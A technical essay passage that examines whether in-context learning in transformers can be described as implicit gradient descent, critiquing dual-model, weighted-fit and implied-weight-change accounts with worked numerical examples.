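The starting weights W_0 also contain D, which includes the demonstrations, so W_0 depends on them. This complicates Ren and Liu's description of W_0 as the information available in the zero-shot case, and of different sets of demonstrations as steps in different directions from the same initialisation. Suppose the exponentials add up to 10 over the question's tokens and 30 over the demonstrations' tokens. The layer would divide by 10 without demonstrations and by 40 with them, so W_0 φ(q) is a quarter of the zero-shot output. The demonstrations therefore shrink the starting prediction as well as adding to it, whereas with linear attention they only add to it.

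Dragutinović and colleagues make the normaliser's role more explicit in their analysis of classification. They assume inputs of length one and move the factor 1/D from the loss into the learning rate, which they call "context-adaptive". This rate depends on where the query lies relative to the demonstrations, and it is smaller when many of them are nearby. They present the adaptive rate as their main departure from standard gradient descent with a kernel. Moving the factor doesn't remove the difficulty, because people normally set a learning rate without looking at the test input.

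We can't drop D either. In the example, the sum for the query 3 is 1,653.9 before the division, and repeating both demonstrations would double it. *Test-time regression* (2025), a paper that derives attention layers from regression problems, points out that the output of linear attention can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. Such growth makes training unstable, and dividing by a total is one remedy.

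### Two dual models and a division

To get the query out of the training step, we can train two dual models on the same inputs. One has the labels v_i, and the other has the label 1 for every token. Both start from zero and take one step on an inner-product loss without D:

```
A = Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)       (labels v_i)
b = Σ_i φ(k_i)             (labels 1)
h = A φ(q) / (b · φ(q))
```

The second model's prediction, b · φ(q), is exactly D. Neither A nor b depends on the query, so we can train both models once and test them on any input. In the example, the two predictions for the query 3 are 1,653.9 and 423.5, and dividing them gives 3.91. For the query 1, they are 35.0 and 10.1, which gives 3.46.

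This also means that adding demonstrations no longer changes the starting weights, although those weights still depend on the question. We can start with the sums over the question's tokens and let the gradient step add the sums over the demonstrations. Before the step, the ratio of the two predictions is exactly the zero-shot output, with the same caveats as for linear attention.

Gradient descent now explains only the numerator and the denominator of the attention output. No training step on either loss divides one by the other.

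### A similarity that can grow without limit

Ren and Liu's loss uses the dot product of labels and predictions without dividing by their lengths, so a prediction can lower the loss by overshooting its label. If the label is 2, a prediction of 200 scores a hundred times better than a prediction of 2. Ren and Liu therefore overstate the case when they write that the loss "can be regarded as the cosine similarity" between labels and predictions, which never exceeds one, and that training makes each prediction as close as possible to its label. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the loss can fall to minus infinity because it lacks this division, and they suggest a penalty on large weights.

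The description would be right if the value vectors and the dual model's predictions had length one. Half the squared distance would then equal one minus the dot product, so all three measures would agree. But nothing in an attention layer gives these vectors that length. A cosine loss would also produce a different gradient step. It depends only on a prediction's direction, so its gradient could rotate the prediction but never lengthen it. It is also undefined when the prediction is zero, which is where a dual model with zero starting weights begins.

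A limit on the size of W gives the loss a minimum, but not necessarily a useful one. Ren and Liu apply their loss to von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where each label y_i is the dot product of the input with a vector of true weights w. They claim that if the dual model's weights may be no longer than w, the minimum is w itself. This holds only in special cases. Suppose w is (1, 1) and the demonstrations have inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 2 and 1. The inner-product loss, apart from a constant factor, is then

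```
−(2 × 2a + 1 × b) = −(4a + b)    for weights (a, b)
```

and its minimum among weights no longer than (1, 1) is about (1.37, 0.34). The predictions for the two training inputs are 2.74 and 0.34. Squared error recovers (1, 1) exactly. The inner-product loss favours directions in which the inputs are large, so it needs the same condition on the inputs as a single gradient step from zero.

### The numerical check

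Ren and Liu also compared a single attention layer with its dual model in experiments. They trained the layer on prompts of 15 demonstration tokens and one query token. Each demonstration token held 11 random numbers and a label computed from them by a fixed linear rule, and the query token had a zero in place of its label. In the attention layer, they replaced the exact exponential with 1,200 random features, 100 for each of the 12 numbers in a token. They then built the dual model from the trained layer's weights, using the same features, and trained it on the 15 implied pairs. Its test prediction matched the layer's output exactly. The two also matched when the labels followed a cosine rule, with 127 demonstrations, and an exponential rule, with 511.

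The paper reports the first match after "N = 15 epochs", although the theorem requires a single step. Presumably each epoch processed one demonstration token, since 15 passes over the whole set would have added the full update 15 times. With the inner-product loss, taking one step per token gives the same result as one step on all 15 tokens, because the error signals don't depend on the current weights.

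The algebra guarantees an exact match when both sides use the same features, so the experiment confirms the derivation and the code. It doesn't test how well 1,200 features approximate real softmax attention. In a separate check, the estimates improved with more features, though some of the larger attention values were still inaccurate at 1,200.

The experiment is also weak evidence about in-context learning. Ren and Liu tried training the layer on a different linear rule at each step, but a single layer had trouble learning, so they used one rule throughout. A layer trained on the same rule in every prompt can store it in its weights and doesn't need to infer it from the demonstrations. The dual model would match the layer whether it stored the rule or inferred it. Ren and Liu note that the match would hold even for arbitrary or randomly initialised weights.

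### The comparison with contrastive learning

Ren and Liu also want the dual model to explain what an attention layer learns from the demonstrations, so they turn to contrastive learning, which trains a network without human labels. In a typical version, the network receives two altered copies of one photograph, such as two different crops, and training makes its outputs for them similar. Training also pushes these outputs away from the outputs for other photographs, called negative samples, which prevents the network from giving the same output for every input.

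Some methods don't use negative samples. They pass one copy through a network and then a small predictor, and train the predictor's output to match a second network's output for the other copy. During each update they treat the second output as a fixed target.

In the comparison, the key W_K x_i and the value W_V x_i are two altered copies of the same token. The dual model's weights W act as the predictor, which is trained to map the key's features to the value. The value is a fixed target because the training step doesn't change W_V. This makes sense of the odd fact that the labels come from the tokens themselves, with nobody supplying a correct answer for each token of "sea otter => loutre de mer".

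Ren and Liu list some differences between the dual model and contrastive methods. The dual model has no networks to process the two copies, and it uses the predictor at test time, whereas contrastive methods usually discard it. It also has no negative samples, which they suggest may limit what the layer can learn. They later use these differences as ideas for modified attention layers.

The missing networks seem to me the most serious difference. Contrastive learning aims to learn a good representation, but here the representations of both copies are fixed before the step. The model only fits fixed labels to fixed inputs, which is ordinary supervised learning with unusual labels. The two copies may also share no content. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the key keeps only a demonstration's input, and if the starting weights are zero, the value keeps only its label. Two crops of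 a photograph are alike because they show the same thing, but an input and its label can be related in any way the task requires.

### What the generalisation bound covers

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than its training data would suggest. Ren and Liu derive one for the dual model. They assume that the N demonstration tokens are a random sample of all the tokens that could occur for the task, and that the weights W have length at most w. Let f̂ be the model within that limit with the lowest average inner-product loss on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on a new token satisfies

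```
L(f̂) ≤ L(f) + O( w ρ d_o √Tr(K) / N + √(log(1/δ) / N) )
```

for any other model f within the limit. Here d_o is the length of the value vectors, ρ is an upper limit on the lengths of labels and predictions, and Tr(K) is the sum of exp(‖k_i‖²) over the sample. If the keys have similar lengths, Tr(K) grows in proportion to N, so both terms shrink like 1/√N. The authors note that this agrees with the observation that more demonstrations usually help.

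The agreement is rather loose. The bound concerns the inner-product loss on value vectors, and a low loss doesn't imply a correct answer to the question in the prompt. The bound holds for any fixed key and value matrices, including random ones that can't do the task. It also leaves out the factor 1/D, and therefore the query. And text doesn't consist of independent draws, since "loutre de mer" follows "sea otter" as its French translation.

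The model f̂ also differs slightly from the one that attention computes. On a linear loss, the best weights of limited length point along the negative gradient, so a single gradient step from zero finds the right direction, but the resulting weights don't generally have the length w that the theorem assumes. The bound can also be very large in practice. For keys of length 3, exp(‖k‖²) is about 8,100, which makes the first term 90 times what it would be with the factor 1/√N alone.

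### Softmax attention as an exact weighted fit

If we give up the idea of one dual model for all queries, softmax attention has a simpler description with a standard loss. We fix the query and look for a single vector c that is close to the value vectors, where tokens with keys similar to the query count for more:

```
L_q(c)   = ½ Σ_i exp(k_i · q) ‖c − v_i‖²
gradient = D c − Σ_i exp(k_i · q) v_i
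```

The gradient is zero when c equals the attention output h, and this is the only minimum because D is positive. Softmax attention therefore solves a weighted squared-error problem exactly. The implied inputs and labels are still the keys and values, and the weights depend on the query.

We can also describe this as gradient descent. A step with learning rate 1/D takes any starting vector c straight to h:

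```
c − (1/D) (D c − Σ_i exp(k_i · q) v_i) = h
```

In Ren and Liu's loss, we have to insert D by hand to make the two sides agree. Here D is the curvature of the loss, and one step of size 1/D reaches the minimum.

Statisticians know this estimate as Nadaraya-Watson smoothing, after two papers from 1964. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) introduces attention through it. To predict the label of a new input, the method averages the labels in the training data and gives more weight to examples near the new input. A common choice is a Gaussian weight, which falls off with the squared distance. Its relation to softmax follows from expanding the square:

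```
exp(k · q) = exp(−½ ‖k − q‖²) × exp(½ ‖k‖²) × exp(½ ‖q‖²)
```

The last factor is the same for all tokens and cancels when we divide by D. The middle factor cancels only if all the keys have the same length. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) points out that the match with Gaussian smoothing is exact in models that normalise their queries and keys. In other models, longer keys get extra weight regardless of how near they are to the query.

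The example shows both the extra weight and a more basic limitation:

| Query | D | Softmax attention | Gaussian smoothing | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 3.46 | 2.76 | 2 |
| 3 | 423.5 | 3.91 | 3.64 | 6 |

The query 1 equals the key 1, whose value is 2, but softmax attention returns 3.46 because the longer key, 2, gets almost three times the weight. For every query, both kinds of average stay between the smallest and largest values, 2 and 4. The weighted fit has only the constant c and no slope, so a single softmax head whose values are the labels can't extrapolate to 6 as a regression line can. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that several heads together can approximate gradient steps on convex losses.

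*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that classical smoothing measures similarity only by the distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from data that include the answers. The transformer learns this measure during training. For a given prompt, the measure is fixed and the layer only averages.

For one softmax head, I find the weighted fit a better description than the inner-product step, because its loss is standard and has a minimum that the layer reaches. But the fitted "model" is a single vector that has to be refitted for each query, so the description makes in-context learning look more like consulting similar examples than like training. The loss isn't unique here either. If the values are one-hot labels, for instance, the same weighted average also minimises a weighted cross-entropy.

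### Gradient descent on a function

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) give a third description in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*. It keeps the squared error on the task's own labels and also allows nonlinear predictions. Like von Oswald and colleagues, they put an input x_i and its label y_i in each token and choose the layer's weights by hand. They replace the dot product inside attention with a kernel K.

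Functional gradient descent changes the prediction function f directly instead of adjusting a list of weights. For squared error, each step has the form

```
f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x, x_i)
```

where r is the step size. At every training input, the step adds a bump whose height is proportional to the remaining error there, and the kernel determines the bump's shape. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the attention layers use the kernel K, each layer can carry out one such step. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, this is von Oswald and colleagues' construction again. With K(x, x_i) = exp(x · x_i), it describes softmax attention without the division.

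Softmax attention itself isn't covered by that proof, because the division makes the similarity asymmetric and it is then no longer a kernel. With the same hand-chosen weights, a softmax layer computes

```
f_new(x) = f(x) + (r/D(x)) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) exp(x · x_i)
```

So the step size again depends on the test input. Cheng and colleagues call the two algorithms very similar, with the normaliser as the only difference.

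If f starts at zero and r is 1, the first step returns the softmax outputs of the running example, 3.91 for the query 3 and 3.46 for the query 1. The predictions for the two training inputs are 3.46 and 3.76, so the errors are −1.46 and 0.24. The second step averages these errors with the same attention weights and adds the result to the first predictions, giving 4.06 for the query 3 and 3.24 for the query 1. Both have moved towards the regression answers, 6 and 2. The prediction for the query 3 can leave the range of the labels, 2 to 4, because the second step averages errors, which can be negative, instead of the labels. Further steps reduce the errors on the demonstrations to zero, though the resulting curve needn't be the straight line.

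In experiments, Cheng and colleagues generated labels from random functions, using a chosen kernel to set the correlation between a function's values at two inputs. They then trained transformers with linear, ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero), exponential and softmax attention. Among the transformers without softmax, the most accurate was generally the one whose attention matched the kernel used to generate the labels. Their theory predicts this when that kernel is a true kernel, since the matching transformer's predictions then approach the best possible ones as the number of layers grows.

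Softmax did surprisingly well on labels from the exponential kernel, even though its division means it no longer matches that kernel. With three layers and at least six demonstrations, it beat exponential attention. With 14 demonstrations, the gap was very small from six layers onwards, and with only six demonstrations, exponential attention was the most accurate from five layers onwards. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. The weighted fit may explain why softmax would need fewer steps, since dividing by D sets a sensible step size for each query, whereas exponential attention uses one step size per layer for all queries.

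## Adding the MLP and more layers

In a transformer, the attention output h passes through an MLP before it reaches the next attention layer. Ren and Liu extend the dual model to this case. Their MLP multiplies h by a matrix, adds a vector, sets negative entries to zero (the ReLU function) and then applies a second matrix and vector:

```
output = W_2 ReLU(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2
```

Only the ReLU is nonlinear. For one particular h, we can replace it with a diagonal matrix S that has a 1 for every active unit, meaning every entry that ReLU leaves alone, and a 0 for every other unit. The whole MLP then becomes linear:

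```
output = W_F h + b_F,    where W_F = W_2 S W_1  and  b_F = W_2 S b_1 + b_2
```

The attention output h is a sum of value vectors with various weights, so multiplying h by W_F is the same as multiplying each value vector by W_F. The new dual model is f(u) = Wφ(u) + b, with starting weights W_F W_0 and with b fixed at b_F. Ren and Liu prove that its prediction equals the MLP's output after one gradient step on

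```
L(W) = −(1/(ηD)) Σ_i (W_F W_V x_i) · (Wφ(W_K x_i) + b)
```

The training inputs and the test input are the same as before, but the labels are now W_F W_V x_i. (The paper's main text misprints them as W_F W_K x_i. The theorem and its proof have W_V.)

### The labels now depend on the question

Different attention outputs activate different MLP units, so W_F changes with the query. In the running example, softmax attention returned 3.46 for the query 1 and 3.91 for the query 3. Suppose the MLP computes ReLU(h) + ReLU(h − 3.7). For the query 1, only the first unit is active, W_F is 1, and the labels are still 2 and 4. For the query 3, both units are active, W_F is 2, and the labels double to 4 and 8. Adding the bias b_F = −3.7 then gives an output of about 4.1.

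So the same two demonstrations have different labels for different queries. In softmax attention without an MLP, the query changed the size of the training step through D, but here it changes the labels the dual model trains on. When h is a vector, W_F can change the direction of the labels as well as their length. This also removes the advantage the inner-product loss had with attention alone, because its labels now depend on the query too.

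As Ren and Liu point out, W_F is fixed once we know the model, the demonstrations and the query. But to find the active units we need h, the output that the dual model of the attention layer was supposed to predict, so we can write down the labels only after running the attention layer. It is simpler to end the dual model at the attention output and treat the MLP as a fixed function applied to its prediction. The labels are then W_V x_i for every query.

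Ren and Liu also use the theorem to suggest why MLPs need more hidden units than a token vector has entries. If fewer units are active than a token vector has entries, W_F has reduced rank, and different value vectors can end up with the same label. But their simplified transformer has no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With a skip connection around the MLP, the matrix that multiplies the value vectors is I + W_F, which normally has full rank even if W_F doesn't. They also suggest that the compression from W_F's reduced rank forces the model to learn better features. The theorem doesn't support this, because the features and labels are both fixed before the step.

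In a stack of layers, the same MLP also affects the next attention layer's training inputs, because that layer computes its keys and values from the MLP's output. Von Oswald and colleagues use MLPs this way for nonlinear regression. The MLP computes features of the inputs, and attention trains a linear model on those features.

### A separate dual model for each layer

For several softmax attention layers without MLPs, Ren and Liu give each layer its own dual model. If x_i^(l) is token i after l layers, then layer l supplies the training pairs

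```
input:  W_K^(l) x_i^(l−1)
label:  W_V^(l) x_i^(l−1)
```

and the test input is W_Q^(l) times the query token after l − 1 layers. The dual model takes one step on the inner-product loss, and its prediction is the query token after layer l.

The next layer also needs updated demonstration tokens. To get these from the same dual model, we give it a demonstration token's query vector and subtract its prediction before training from its prediction after training. This removes the query token's contribution, which is necessary because the demonstration tokens in this theorem attend to one another but not to the query token. A scale factor then corrects the softmax denominator.

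In GPT models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. We could still train the dual model on one token at a time, but we'd have to record each demonstration token's output right after training on that token, before training on later ones.

A stack of twelve layers corresponds to twelve dual models, each taking one step from its own starting weights on its own dataset. Nothing one model learns carries over to the next, and no single loss falls from layer to layer. The datasets also become harder to interpret, because after a few layers the token for "mer" may contain information about peppermint. The theorem correctly describes depth, but the word "training" fits it rather poorly.

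### Layers that take successive steps on one loss

Von Oswald and colleagues use depth to take several steps on the same loss. The difficulty is that the second layer should start from the updated weights W_0 + ΔW, while the matrices in the transformer still contain W_0. Their solution follows from rearranging the error on one demonstration:

```
(W_0 + ΔW) x_i − y_i  =  W_0 x_i − (y_i − ΔW x_i)
```

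The updated model's error on the original label equals the old model's error on that label reduced by ΔW x_i. So the layer subtracts ΔW x_i from each label instead of updating the weights, and the next layer, using the same matrices, computes the updated model's error signals.

In the two-pair example with inputs 1 and 2, the first layer left residuals (remaining errors) of 0.5 and 1. A step from zero on these residuals adds 0.3 × (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/2 = 0.375 to the slope, raising it from 1.5 to 1.875.

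| Layer | Labels it receives | Slope it adds | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.25 | 0.094 | 1.969 |

These slopes match those from three steps of ordinary gradient descent on the squared error. In general, L layers perform L steps on one squared-error loss with the original labels. The construction needs skip connections because each layer has to subtract from the existing labels. Trained multi-layer models improve on these plain steps, as a later section describes.

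### Two layers can distinguish losses that one layer can't

A single layer shows the gradient of the dual model's loss only at the starting weights, where many losses have the same gradient. A second layer shows the gradient at another point. In the example, the squared error and the inner-product loss on the original labels have different gradients at that second point, so the second layer rules out the inner-product loss.

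One prompt isn't always enough. We could add a penalty on large weights to the inner-product loss, as Ren and Liu suggest for other reasons, and choose its strength to fit:

```
L_penalty(w) = −5w + 1.25w²
```

Apart from a constant, this is the squared-error loss of the example, so the two losses give the same w at every step. They differ if we change the prompt to inputs 1 and 3 with labels 2 and 6. The first step still gives w = 3 under both losses, but the second gives w = 1.5 under the squared error and w = 3.75 under the inner-product loss with the same penalty. This happens because the penalty has a fixed curvature, while the curvature of the squared error depends on the inputs.

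If the starting weights are zero, the first layer only gives error signals for predictions of zero. In the second layer, predictions vary from prompt to prompt, so we can use many prompts to measure the error signal for many combinations of prediction and label. If it always equals η(y − ŷ), this determines the loss within the range we've tested, except for terms that don't depend on the prediction and a constant factor that can be moved between the loss and the learning rate.

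This argument assumes that all layers share one loss and one set of labels. The inner-product loss fits again if each layer has its own labels, since a step from zero on the labels 0.5 and 1 also adds 0.375. But then we have to infer the labels separately for each layer. With the squared error, we can predict every layer's output from the two original labels and the learning rate, which is a good reason to prefer it.

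### The prompt as a change to the MLP's weights

Dherin and colleagues look for the learning in a different place. In their account, the second model is the MLP itself, and the demonstrations act like a change to its first weight matrix. Let W_0 now be this matrix as pretraining left it, h_0 the attention output for the query token alone, and h_n the output when the n tokens of the context come before it. The MLP's first operation is to multiply its input by W_0. To get the effect of the context without the context, we need a weight change that satisfies

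```
(W_0 + ΔW) h_0 = W_0 h_n
```

Everything after this multiplication then gives the same result, however nonlinear it is. As long as h_0 isn't zero, one solution is

```
ΔW = W_0 (h_n − h_0) h_0ᵀ / ‖h_0‖²
```

because multiplying it by h_0 cancels the denominator and leaves W_0 (h_n − h_0). This ΔW is a single outer product, so its rank is one. Many other matrices would also work, and Dherin and colleagues prove that this is the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Suppose h_0 is (1, 0) and h_n is (1, 1):

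```
W_0 = | 1  2 |      ΔW = | 2  0 |      (W_0 + ΔW) h_0 = W_0 h_n = (3, 1)
      | 0  1 |           | 1  0 |
```

The same change has no effect on a query whose h_0 is (0, 1), because it doesn't alter the output for inputs perpendicular to the original h_0. The demonstrations may well affect that query too, but reproducing that effect takes a different weight change. We therefore have to recompute ΔW for every query and every new token the model generates.

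For linear attention, the context's effect on h is Σ_i v_i (k_i · q), and the weight change becomes

```
ΔW = W_0 (Σ_i v_i ⊗ k_i) q h_0ᵀ / ‖h_0‖²
```

The matrix in brackets is the weight change of the ordinary dual model when the whole context counts as training data. The two accounts therefore contain the same information about the prompt, but here the weight change also depends on the query.

A skip connection around the MLP also carries h directly to the output, so we need a second correction, which adds h_n − h_0 to the MLP's final bias vector. This correction is hardly learning, since it only restores what removing the context took away. With both corrections in every layer, the match holds for a whole stack of layers.

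### The loss for each token

Dherin and colleagues also add the context one token at a time. Let h_i be the attention output with the first i tokens present. The step from W_{i−1} to W_i is then

```
W_i − W_{i−1} = W_0 (h_i − h_{i−1}) h_0ᵀ / ‖h_0‖²
```

They describe this as a gradient step with learning rate 1/‖h_0‖². The loss for token i, which they write as a trace, is equivalent to

```
L_i(W) = −(W_0 (h_i − h_{i−1})) · (W h_0)
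```

This loss is linear in W, because the matrix on the left is the fixed starting value W_0 and W appears only once. It is again an inner-product loss, and it has no minimum unless the token has no effect on the MLP's first multiplication.

This form of the loss also shows the training pairs. For each token i, the input is h_0 and the label is the change that token i makes to W_0 h. The test input is also h_0, so this model trains repeatedly on the only input we test it on, with labels that add up to the required change.

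As before, the loss isn't unique. Since W_{i−1} h_0 equals W_0 h_{i−1}, a step with the same learning rate on the squared error

```
½ ‖W h_0 − W_0 h_i‖²
```

gives the same update. Here the step reaches a minimum, because 1/‖h_0‖² is exactly the learning rate that fits a single example in one step. The choice between the two losses again depends on how we want to describe the layer.

In one special case, these steps do correspond to a recognisable task loss. Dherin and colleagues put an input and its label in each token, use linear attention, and reduce the MLP to a single linear layer with weights (ω_0, −1), where ω_0 is a first guess at the regression weights. With suitable attention matrices, the output is the prediction ω_0 would give after one gradient step on the total squared error. This version sums the errors instead of averaging them, so the learning rate in the running example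 becomes 0.15. If ω_0 is zero, the example gives h_0 = (3, 0), h_n = (0.75, −4.5) and a prediction of 4.5. The construction is close to that of von Oswald and colleagues, but the first guess is in the MLP instead of the value matrix. Dherin and colleagues present it as proof that suitable weights exist, and say that an exact equivalence for general nonlinear networks seems out of reach.

### The numerical checks and a generalisation

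To check the identity in a deep network, Dherin and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer with skip connections and normalisation on linear regression. They computed the weight and bias changes for every layer, then compared the normal run with one that used the changed weights and no context. Over 100 test tasks, the outputs of the intermediate layers agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Since the identity follows from the algebra, this result shows only that rounding errors don't build up much over ten layers.

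In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended an earlier version of the result to every token position instead of only the last, to every layer instead of only the first, and to Pre-LN, the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation that they describe as standard in practice. A Pre-LN model normalises a vector before it enters attention or the MLP. The current version of the paper by Dherin and colleagues also covers stacks with normalisation, but the formula in its theorem normalises after each addition, even though its block is labelled Pre-LN, so Innocenti and Achour's extension still adds the Pre-LN case. They confirmed their result on a five-layer transformer, again with linear regression.

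Their general formula also shows how little the identity requires. If f and g are the MLP's inputs without and with the context, the weight change is

```
ΔW = W_0 (g − f) fᵀ / ‖f‖²
```

and this works for any two vectors, provided f isn't zero. The vector g doesn't have to come from the same token. In the translation prompt, we could give a layer only the final arrow and choose weight and bias changes that make it return its output for "otter". We could just as well take g from a prompt about chemistry. The formula would give a rank-one change in each case, so the fact that one exists tells us nothing about translation.

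### Whether a loss made from the model's own outputs explains anything

To write down the labels in the per-token loss, we have to run the attention layer on the prompt and record h_1, h_2 and so on. The loss then reproduces the run that we used to define it, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do with a new demonstration or question, and no observation could show that it is wrong. We can test the squared-error account of regression because its labels are in the prompt, which lets us calculate its prediction before running the transformer.

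Dherin and colleagues see the substance of their result in the structure of the gradient, which measures how much each token changes the attention output. This change is useful to know, but we can measure it directly as h_i − h_{i−1}, without using a loss.

One experiment by Dherin and colleagues shows why the extra vocabulary can mislead. As the context got longer, the weight changes from one token to the next shrank smoothly towards zero in a network with attention, but stayed unstable in a recurrent network of similar size. They offer this as an explanation of why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the size of each change is just ‖W_0 (h_i − h_{i−1})‖ / ‖h_0‖, and softmax attention returns a weighted average. Adding one more item to an average of a hundred normally changes it by about a hundredth of the difference between the new item and the average. We'd therefore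 expect the changes to shrink even in an attention layer that had learned nothing.

Comparing the implied weight changes with real training gives better evidence, because the two might not have matched. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on regression and finetuned its MLP weights by gradient descent on the same examples they otherwise put in the prompt. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the real and implied weight changes pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the implied changes are related to the task, at least in a network trained only on regression. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the similarity is due to pretraining.

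Because the exact weight change depends on the query, Dherin and colleagues also tested whether a single change could work for many queries. For one context and a single-layer transformer, they computed the exact weight changes for between 1 and 100 queries, fitted a single matrix to all of them, and tried it on 100 other queries. As the number of fitted queries grew, the error on the new queries approached the error on the fitted ones, and the outputs approached those of the model with its context. A fixed weight change that works for new queries is much closer to what people normally mean by learning.

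With linear attention, an exact fixed change can exist. If h_0 = R x_query for some invertible matrix R, then

```
ΔW = W_0 (Σ_i v_i ⊗ k_i) W_Q R⁻¹
```

has the right effect for every query. This matrix no longer depends on the question, and apart from fixed matrices on either side, it's the weight change of the original dual model. With softmax attention, the context's effect on h isn't a linear function of the query token, so a single matrix can usually only approximate it.

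## From prompt tokens to labelled examples

The identity between attention and a gradient step gives one training pair for each token, but a person who reads a few-shot prompt counts demonstrations. Take a sentiment prompt with two of them:

```
dull plot => bad
great cast => good
weak ending =>
```

If every word, arrow and line break is one token, the two demonstrations contain ten tokens. The dual model then trains on ten pairs rather than two, provided the question's tokens go into the starting weights. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) acknowledges this and treats the demonstrations as just a set of tokens.

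In the first attention layer, a token's vector holds only the word itself and perhaps its position. The pair from "bad" therefore has an input and a label that both come from the word "bad", and nothing in it refers to a dull plot. No pair in this layer links a review to its label. In later layers a token's vector can also hold what earlier layers have copied into it. In a GPT model, whose causal mask keeps tokens from attending to later ones, the possibilities are:

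| Token | Pair in the first layer | What earlier layers can add | Can it link a review to its own label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull, plot | each word with itself | earlier words of the review | no |
| first => | the arrow with itself | "dull plot" | no, the label comes later |
| bad | "bad" with itself | "dull plot" | yes |
| first line break | the break with itself | the first demonstration | yes |
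| great, cast, second => | each token with itself | the first demonstration, part of the second | only for the first review |
| good | "good" with itself | everything before it | yes |
| second line break | the break with itself | both demonstrations | yes |

So the mask determines which tokens could supply a labelled example, and the trained weights determine which of them do.

### Joined tokens and separate tokens

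The regression constructions avoid this problem by putting each input and its label into one token, so that W_K can select the input and W_V the label. Theorists still use the format, for example in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025). We can see how much depends on it by splitting the tokens of the running regression example, with inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 4, and a query of 3:

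```
joined:    (1, 2)  (2, 4)  (3, 0)
separate:  (1, 0)  (0, 2)  (2, 0)  (0, 4)  (3, 0)
```

The layer that predicted 4.5 with joined tokens predicts 0 with separate tokens, because each separate token has either a key of zero or a value of zero. The dual model's training data are now 1 → 0, 0 → 2, 2 → 0 and 0 → 4, and a gradient step from zero on these pairs leaves the slope at zero.

An earlier layer therefore has to bring each input together with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single attention layer can do this if each token also contains a code for its position. Each code is a vector with a 1 in a different place and 0 everywhere else. A token's key is its own position code, and its query is the code of the next position. The dot product of that query with a key is 1 for the next token and 0 for all the others, so linear attention copies only the next token's content.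 Softmax attention needs larger scores to come close to this. With five tokens, scores of 1 and 0 put only 40 percent of the attention on the right token, while scores of 10 and 0 put more than 99.9 percent there.

This copying layer also has a dual model. Its training inputs are positions and its labels are the contents of the tokens, so the gradient step builds a lookup table from position to content. The identity applies in the same way to this step and to the regression step in the next layer, although copying a neighbour gives the dual model no information about the slope.

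To find out whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on separate tokens. The final loss matched one step of gradient descent, not two, as expected if the first layer does the copying. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. Training took about ten times as long as with joined tokens, and it worked only when the first layer used softmax attention instead of linear attention. These findings, which the paper calls preliminary, show fairly directly that the first layer copies, but the matching loss is their only evidence that the second layer performs the gradient step.

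This network copies each label backwards onto the input before it. In a GPT model, an input token can't attend to the label that comes after it, so the model has to copy the input forwards onto the label's token instead.

### A theorem for deeper networks

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, extend the analysis to linear-attention transformers with L layers. Each demonstration consists of two tokens, (x_i, 0) and (0, y_i), and the prompt ends with the query and an empty token for the answer. They study critical points of the training loss, where its gradient with respect to the transformer's weights is zero, and prove that the gradient can be made as small as we like within a family of weights with a particular structure. In this family, the first layer can join each x_i with its y_i. The other L − 1 layers then run GD++, a variant of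 gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer so that the fit converges faster.

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and true weights, with covariance matrices that are inverses of each other. It also constrains the attention matrices to treat inputs, labels and positions separately. Because inputs and labels occupy different halves of the vector, adding the two tokens joins them without mixing their contents. A further theorem drops the assumption of separate halves, so inputs and labels share one half of the vector and the other half starts empty. The first layer then copies each x_i into the empty half of its label's token, which is the direction of copying that a GPT model needs.

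The theorem alone is rather weak evidence about training, because all-zero weights belong to the same family and are also a critical point. They make the attention output zero, and changing any single matrix leaves it at zero. Experiments give stronger evidence. In networks that Dong and colleagues trained, the weights that act on positions had the predicted block structure. The best two- and three-layer networks on separate tokens performed better than joined-token networks with one layer fewer, but worse than those with the same number of layers. The first layer can't yet update the labels, but it does transform the inputs, which the paper counts as half a step.

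Prompts also contain tokens that are neither input nor label, such as the arrow. When Dong and colleagues put an empty token between x_i and y_i, their theorem allows the first layer to fill it with a weighted sum of all the demonstrations. In the running example, weights of one half would give (1.5, 3). This point lies on the same line as the demonstrations, so later layers can use it as an extra training example. An implied pair can therefore be a blend of several demonstrations. Any such blend is a correct example in linear regression without noise, but an equal blend of a bad review and a good one has no obvious label.

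### What label tokens hold in language models

Several studies have looked for the same pairing of inputs with labels in pretrained models. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Llama 3 and Falcon models on sentence classification, and compared their internal vectors with those of a model built to represent sentences. The content of a review appeared first at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:", and then at the label token. The attention heads that copy this content to the label token behaved almost identically when the label was wrong. They also copied preceding tokens onto later ones elsewhere in the text, so the copying seems to be a general behaviour learned in pretraining.

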